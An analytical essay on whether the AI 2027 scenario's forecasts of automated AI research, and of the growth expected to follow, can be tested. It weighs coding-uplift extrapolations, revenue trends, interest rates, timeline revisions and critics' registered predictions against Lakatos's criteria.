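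Le Verrier later tried the same thing with Mercury, whose orbit also differed slightly from predictions. He proposed a planet even closer to the Sun, called Vulcan, but nobody ever found it. The philosopher Imre Lakatos offered a way to distinguish good ways of saving a theory from bad ones. A good one makes new predictions that people can check, and at least some of them come true. A theory is degenerating if its defenders only explain away failures after they happen.

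### Did the forecasters add late growth after the fact?

*AI 2027* centrally claims that AI will soon automate AI research. To predict ordinary national economic figures until then, a forecaster also has to assume that businesses adopt AI slowly, that labs keep their best models to themselves for a while, and that the takeoff lasts months rather than years. If American productivity growth jumped to 5% in 2027 while people still did most AI research, the forecaster could give up the assumption of slow adoption and keep the short timeline. Economic results can therefore refute the expectation of small early effects without refuting the predicted date of automation.

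Kokotajlo was already arguing in 2020 that growth would come late, so the forecasters didn't add that prediction to excuse the figures for 2026. It could still become an excuse if they kept the explanation and postponed the forecast date each time it passed.

Lakatos would also ask what the idea predicts that other views don't. Ordinary productivity growth doesn't qualify, because nearly everyone expected it. A better candidate is that AI would noticeably speed up research inside the labs while national figures stayed normal. METR recently estimated that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, although METR wouldn't be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. On a logarithmic scale, that means AI alone speeds up progress by:

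2^0.8 ≈ 1.7 times

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) concludes that this would put AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of *AI 2027*. This result is the best evidence yet for the research-first ordering, because the latest productivity growth was close to its long-run average, but it depends heavily on a rough estimate. At the bottom of METR's range, the same calculation gives a speed-up of only 1.2, slightly less than the 1.25 that the scenario's multiplier implies for early 2026.

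In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam reports that the length of real research tasks AI completes inside OpenAI with 80% reliability grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than it does in *AI 2027* or in extrapolations of METR's tests. Naam thinks tests overstate AI's abilities because their designers choose tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, while real work is messier.

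Both findings could be true. They concern different companies, and Anthropic hasn't released data as detailed as OpenAI's. AI could also make research much faster by doing many short jobs well, even if it still failed at long ones. But a lab isn't fully automated until AI can do the last jobs that people still do there, so Naam's measure may be the better guide to when full automation will come.

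### What does AI 2027 rule out?

*AI 2027* aims to be testable. Its introduction gives "predictive accuracy" as the goal and says the writers tried to be as concrete and quantitative as possible. When the AI Futures Project graded the predictions for 2025, it described them as "concrete, falsifiable". Many of them are, including those for revenue, valuations and test scores.

The claims that matter most for the economy have no numbers attached, so someone else has to work out what would contradict them. These are my suggestions:

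| Claim | Result that would count heavily against it |
|---|---|
| AI automates coding at a leading lab by about 2028 | Careful studies in late 2027 still find that AI only doubles engineers' speed |
| AI automates AI research before most other work | AI does a large share of ordinary office work while people still do most AI research |
| The economy changes little until then | TFP grows several times faster than normal before any lab has an automated coder |
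| Explosive growth follows soon afterwards | Growth is still ordinary many years after AI has automated research |

The forecast in each row could be wrong on its own, so it is misleading to ask whether *AI 2027* as a whole is falsifiable. A year of ordinary economic growth before AI research is automated would not contradict any of them.

The way the AI Futures Project learns from its scenario makes the scenario harder to refute. It writes a detailed story, waits, and checks whether events are roughly on track or "veering off in a different direction entirely". If they are on track, it adjusts the remaining dates to match the pace so far. In August 2026, it calculated that an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027 if progress continued at 75% of the scenario's pace, or in early 2028 at 60%.

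Stretching a scenario's dates is reasonable if it has the right events in the right order. But almost any slow year could be read as the same scenario happening more slowly, and the method has no rule for recognising when events are following a different course. The second row of the table would be a good rule. If AI took over accounting and customer service while progress at the labs stayed at its old pace, stretching the dates could not make the scenario fit.

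When asked how much its uncertainty would shrink after another year of data, the AI Futures Project replied that it would probably become at least slightly more confident if timelines looked shorter or about the same. If they looked longer, it might become less confident, because the probability would spread over more years. The reasoning is sound, and saying this in advance is good practice, but widening a forecast after each disappointment makes it harder to refute. A forecaster who puts 80% of her probability between 2027 and 2032 has clearly done badly if nothing has happened by 2033. But if she has meanwhile spread that 80% over 2028 to 2050, nobody can judge the new forecast the same way until the middle of the century.

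### How have the dates moved?

In January 2026 the AI Futures Project published a history of its members' median forecasts of when AGI will arrive. It defines AGI as AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually every cognitive task.

| When | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July (Lifland) or August (Kokotajlo) 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
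| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

If "2028" means the middle of that year, Kokotajlo's forecast date for AGI moved about two and a half years later in nine months, so the expected wait grew longer. Lifland's date moved even more.

Their reasons concerned AI itself. Lifland added two years to his forecast in July 2025 after correcting errors in the group's forecasting model and seeing METR's experiment, in which AI slowed programmers down. He added two more when a new forecasting model gave later dates. Kokotajlo moved his forecast to the end of 2029 after a conversation with the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. The group did not list any economy-wide productivity or employment figure among its recorded reasons, which is consistent with its view that little can be learned from such figures at this stage.

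The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then reversed direction, moving Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. On AXRP, Lifland had already said that his timelines might shorten, mentioning a new Anthropic model and the growth in revenue from Claude Code. The August update moved the dates slightly earlier again.

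The largest recent change in these forecasts came on 10 November 2026, when Lifland and colleagues responded to METR's estimate. They now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. This is roughly an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers if it could have only one of the two. Kokotajlo, who expects the fastest progress of the group, had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

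Kokotajlo and Lifland have both moved their AGI dates later after bad results and earlier after good ones, as they should if evidence can change their minds. Kokotajlo's median was around 2070 in 2018, around 2050 in early 2020 and 2027 by the end of 2022. Lifland's fell from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025, partly because AI had done much better on mathematics and general-knowledge tests than he expected. This record doesn't fit well with the suspicion that people with short timelines always keep AGI the same few years away.

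But frequent revision also makes it unclear which forecast to grade. Someone who says 2028, then 2030, then 2028 again will have been right at some point if AGI arrives in either year. The fair method is to keep every version and score each from the date it came out. By that standard, the medians of April 2025 are still unresolved, and 2027 will be the first real test of the November update.

The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of the latest revision but thought much of it should have happened months earlier. Anthropic and OpenAI had already described their internal pace, and he asked why forecasters needed METR to confirm it. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. If nobody slows development, he would be surprised, though not shocked, to see nothing close to such a researcher by the end of 2028.

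### The condition added in August 2026

The August update also clarified that the group's dates would from then on assume AI development went "as fast as is technically feasible". The group's supplementary material had implied that its forecasts allowed for slowdowns by governments or companies, but members hadn't thought much about this, and some had assumed there would be none. They decided that forecasting the fastest feasible pace would be more informative than guessing how likely various slowdowns were.

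A few invented numbers show how much the condition can matter. Suppose the chance of an automated coder by the end of 2028 is 60% at full speed but only 25% if there is a substantial slowdown, and suppose the chance of such a slowdown is 40%. Then the chance that it actually arrives by the end of 2028 is:

(0.6 × 60%) + (0.4 × 25%) = 46%

The group's published 60% applies only if no slowdown happens, so a reader who took it as a prediction about the real world would be 14 points too high. There is a 40% chance that a slowdown does happen, and then nobody could grade the forecast.

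If the automated coder arrives later than forecast, the group could blame pauses in AI training, and that explanation would sometimes be right. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and the Associated Press reported a broader pause in September. Anthropic said it had suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks.

Under this condition, an automated coder that arrives late may not count against the forecast, even though one that arrives early despite the pauses will count as a success. The group doesn't seem to have added the condition to escape refutation, since its timelines were getting shorter at the time and it explained the change openly.

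The group could restore most of the forecast's testability by defining in advance what counts as a slowdown. If every leading lab stopped training for two months, a fair grader would extend the deadline by two months. A pause at one company should count for less, because the automated coder is a milestone for the leading company and a rival might carry on. Cautious working habits are harder to allow for, since nobody knows how fast a lab would have gone without them. Publishing an unconditional probability alongside the conditional one would deal with those cases, because that probability could be graded without estimating how much the habits slowed the lab.

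### Critics who put their own predictions on record

In *My AI Predictions for 2027*, the programmer Taylor Lunt (2025) thought *AI 2027* was guesswork made to look rigorous by its 193 pages of supporting research. For example, its forecast of the step from a superhuman coder to a superhuman researcher depends on guesses about how many years that step would take human researchers. Lunt admitted that he was guessing too, and thought neither side could prove its case before the predicted date.

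Lunt therefore registered predictions that, by the end of 2027, AI won't have automated AI research, outperformed most AI researchers and programmers, or taken many jobs except in a few fields. Lunt also predicted that AI won't substantially speed up software projects by then, and that experts will broadly agree that large language models have reached a plateau. The scenario claims that by July 2027 developers will be making games of 2025 quality in a month, and Lunt specifically predicted that they won't be.

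Much of this was not a clean test, as the authors' replies showed. Lifland agreed with most of the list in the median case, because he expected events to move more slowly than in *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo pointed out that everyone on the team thought timelines were probably longer than 2027, and asked when Lunt expected a superhuman coder. Lunt said 2050, with very little confidence, and thought it would take until at least 2037. Kokotajlo thought it would probably arrive within about five years, and the rest of the team thought within about ten.

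The clearest disagreement concerned the years from 2028 to 2037. If Lunt is right about 2027, that will be strong evidence against the November 2026 update but only mild evidence against what the authors believed in April 2025. Lunt also worried that people would take AI safety less seriously if 2028 arrived and nothing in the story had happened. Lifland called this a very reasonable concern and said the authors probably should have made their uncertainty clearer at the start, or taken the time to rewrite the story with later dates.

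Some of Lunt's predictions already look doubtful. The research group P-Zero gave AI eight tasks from real AI development and compared it with 24 human experts, at least two per task. NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 beat the human baseline at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost per attempt. This result is hard to reconcile with a plateau. It doesn't show that AI outperforms most AI researchers at their jobs, because the test had only eight tasks and covered designing experiments and interpreting results but not choosing what to study.

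The blogger tailwindthinking argued in *you can ignore that ai 2027 forecast* (July 2025) that AI 2027 gave too little reason to believe in the superhuman coder at all. Writing code is only part of a researcher's job, and the blogger saw no clear path to AI that could reliably judge whether results were sound or weigh different lines of research. The blogger also took the labs' push to sell products as a sign that they weren't close to AGI, reasoning that labs that were close would tell their investors to wait while they raced to finish it.

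That last argument is testable, and it hasn't held up well. Since then, Anthropic has sold far more than it did in 2025, and METR thinks Anthropic's research has sped up at the same time. A lab can use revenue from sales to pay for the computers it needs for research. Even OpenBrain sells products throughout *AI 2027*.

### Long timelines have the same protection

People who expect AGI to take decades can also explain away unwelcome results. Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow adoption whatever AI can do, so neither a surprisingly capable model in 2027 nor ordinary economic growth would refute their view. They accept, however, that a self-improvement loop would count against it.

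Forecasters with long timelines can also avoid refutation by discounting test scores. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* notes that someone can have long timelines without expecting slow progress on tests, if they think the tests are a poor guide to real ability. It calls this a crucial difference between Lifland and the AI company Mechanize. A perfect score on a difficult programming test would then do little to change Mechanize's view, just as ordinary GDP growth does little to change Lifland's.

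Each side can thus discount the measure that the other trusts, and both may be right to do so, because tests leave out much of what makes work difficult and GDP responds late. But if forecasters with long timelines dismiss test scores now and blame slow adoption later, they should name in advance a result that would change their minds, just as *AI 2027* should.

### Extrapolating the coding uplift

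The most useful test available now is how much AI speeds up programmers at the labs. The AI Futures Project's model originally relied on METR's time horizons to forecast when an automated coder would arrive, but it is unclear how long a horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* introduced this speedup, called coding uplift, as the basis for its preferred method.

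The simple version assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Subtracting one makes sense because an uplift of 1 means that AI isn't helping at all. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and a required uplift of 20 for the automated coder. Uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19:

number of doublings = log₂(19 ÷ 1) ≈ 4.25

time needed = 4.25 × 5 months ≈ 21 months

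Counting from mid-August 2026, that gives May 2028. The calculation also says what should happen on the way:

| Month | Coding uplift |
|---|---|
| August 2026 | 2 |
| January 2027 | 3 |
| June 2027 | 5 |
| November 2027 | 9 |
| April 2028 | 17 |
| May 2028 | 20 |

These figures make it possible to refute the forecast well before GDP data could. If a good study found an uplift of 2.5 in November 2027, the extrapolation would have failed badly. A finding of 2.5 in January would be weak evidence, because nobody can measure uplift that precisely.

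The date depends heavily on the inputs. Changing one at a time gives:

| Change | Months needed | Arrival |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
| Current uplift is 4 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Current uplift is 1.04 | 44 | spring 2030 |
| Doubling takes 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Doubling takes 8 months | 34 | June 2029 |
| Required uplift is 32 | 25 | September 2028 |

The uplift of 4 is the average from Anthropic's April 2026 survey. Kokotajlo treats 1.04, the bottom of METR's range in its later study, as roughly a lower bound. The figure of 32 comes from the group's full model. I chose the eight-month doubling time as an example of slower growth.

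The doubling time is the weakest input. Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of 1.25 with a model released in September 2025 and an uplift of 4 with one released in April 2026. Uplift minus one therefore rose from 0.25 to 3, or about three and a half doublings in seven months, which is one every two months. The group lengthened this to three and a half months because the newer model was unusually good for its date. Kokotajlo then settled on five months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt.

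The two surveys also measured different things. The earlier figure is the median among 30 of the heaviest users of Claude Code, and the later one is a geometric mean. A small error in the earlier figure matters a lot because the doublings are counted after subtracting 1 from each speedup. If those users were 1.1 times as fast, the rise to 4 took almost five doublings instead of three and a half. A company could settle much of this by randomly choosing which tasks its engineers do with AI, as METR did, and repeating the experiment every six months.

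### Revenue compared with capability

The AI Futures Project also extrapolates revenue, which is easier to measure. It found that the leading AI developer's annualised revenue has grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index has recently been rising by about 15 points a year, so the trend implies tenfold revenue growth a year. The group expects growth to slow and uses five- to sevenfold a year as its current rate.

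If the index kept rising while revenue levelled off, either the index would have stopped measuring abilities that customers want or customers would have become slower to adopt them. Either would weaken this method of forecasting when the automated coder will arrive, but AI research could still be speeding up.

The revenue trend also limits how long national economic figures can go without showing unusual change. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue for 2026 was about $68 billion at an annual rate. If that grew five to seven times in a year, it would reach $340 billion to $476 billion, or 1.1% to 1.6% of American GDP. Customers wouldn't keep paying that much unless they gained at least as much in return, and other AI companies would have sales too. Some customers would be abroad, but the American gains should still be large enough for economists to notice by 2028. A forecaster who relies on this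 trend and doesn't expect an automated coder until 2029 can't also expect the national figures to show no unusual change until then.

### Anthropic's prediction and a date to judge it

In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. By this it meant systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and can work alone for days or weeks. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* turned this into something people could check. Powerful AI should be able to do three things:

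- automate AI research and development almost completely
- do nearly all the remote scientific research of a typical company or laboratory in most relevant fields
- do the vast majority of office jobs that people can do remotely.

If AI obviously can't do any of these by the start of July 2027, the prediction was false. The prediction is about what AI can do, so slow adoption wouldn't excuse its failure. Anthropic would still have been right if AI could do most office jobs but there weren't yet enough computers to do them all at once.

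In late 2025, Redwood Research gave the prediction about a 6% chance of coming true. It also compressed the timeline of *AI 2027* to work out what should happen first if the prediction were right. Research engineers would be 1.8 times as fast in March 2026, almost three times as fast in June and about five times as fast in September. AI would take over research engineering by December and the rest of AI research by February 2027.

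Whether Anthropic is on schedule depends on whose estimate of uplift one accepts. Its staff reported a fourfold uplift in April 2026, which is ahead of Redwood Research's checkpoints, while Kokotajlo estimated twofold in August, which is well behind. But Redwood Research's sceptical forecast had engineers reaching roughly twofold only by early 2027, so even Kokotajlo's estimate suggests faster progress than Redwood Research expected.

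Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, has given a similar but slightly later date. According to NDTV, he wrote in October 2026 that full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors, was more likely to become possible in 2027 than in 2028. He had previously favoured 2028, so early 2027 wasn't everyone's best guess even within Anthropic.

If Anthropic meant its prediction as a 50% chance, a failure in July 2027 would be only moderate evidence against its judgement, since half of such predictions should fail. Redwood Research argues that the prediction's proponents should still admit the failure and revise their views. Outsiders might also have to wait to find out whether the prediction failed, because a lab could keep its best model private while its employees knew whether the model could automate research.

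### What interest rates can reveal

In 2023, the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish proposed using long-term interest rates, adjusted for inflation, to test whether investors expect transformative AI soon. People who expect to be much richer in ten years, or to be killed by AI before then, have less reason to save now, so they demand a higher return for lending. Both beliefs should therefore raise these rates. The rates were low at the time, and the three concluded that investors weren't expecting transformative AI soon.

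In the simplest version of the theory, the real interest rate is a measure of impatience plus the growth rate of consumption. With 1% for impatience and 2% for growth, the rate is 3%. Now suppose investors see a 10% chance that growth will stay at 2% for two years and then run at 30% for eight. In that case short-term rates would average about 25% over the decade. The price of a bond that pays $1 after ten years is the average of its prices in the two cases:

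0.9 × e^(−0.30) + 0.1 × e^(−2.54) ≈ $0.675

That price corresponds to a yield of 3.9%, almost a percentage point higher than without the 10% chance. At a 50% chance, the yield would be 8.9%.

Interest rates are a good test of what investors believe and can be checked every working day, but they are a much weaker test of what will happen. If most investors have never taken *AI 2027* seriously, rates will stay low whether or not the scenario is right. Rates can also rise because of government borrowing or the cost of building data centres.

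The interest-rate test is more useful when combined with share prices. In futures like *AI 2027*, long-term real rates and share prices both rise if investors expect the whole economy to grow much faster. If AI shares boom while long-term real rates hardly move, investors probably expect AI companies to become very profitable in an otherwise ordinary economy, so the boom would be poor evidence that they expect explosive growth.

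### How soon must growth follow?

The forecast can eventually be tested against economic data. Lifland summarised the scenario on AXRP as an intelligence explosion in 2027 and an industrial explosion in 2028. If AI automates research and the economy still does not change much, slow adoption will at some point stop being a good explanation.

The answer depends on how long the takeoff lasts. In early 2026, Kokotajlo's median time from full coding automation to superintelligence was about one year. Lifland's was about two, but he gave a one-in-five chance that it would take ten years or more. If coding is fully automated in May 2028 and fast growth begins one year after superintelligence, Kokotajlo's median would put fast growth in 2030 and Lifland's in 2031.

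Subtracting one median date from another can give the wrong length for these intervals. Lifland's median dates for the automated coder and AGI were three years apart, but his median for the time between them was 1.25 years. This can happen when the distributions for the first date and the interval both have long right tails. A grader who used three years would allow more than twice his median interval.

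Ordinary growth in 2031 would count strongly against Kokotajlo's forecast, but Lifland's gives it roughly even odds, and still about a 20% chance in 2039. Either of them could make their forecast testable sooner by naming a growth figure now. For instance, they could predict that American GDP will grow by at least 10% in some calendar year within four years of the automated coder. It hasn't grown that fast since the Second World War.

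If growth then stayed at 2%, a defender might blame building permits and the time it takes to construct factories. In *AI 2027*, superintelligence overcomes most of those obstacles within about a year, so this explanation would be a real change to the theory. By Lakatos's standard, the change would be respectable if it came with a new prediction, for example that output had already soared in software, design and other work that needs no permits or factories. If output was ordinary there too, permits and construction times could not explain the delay.
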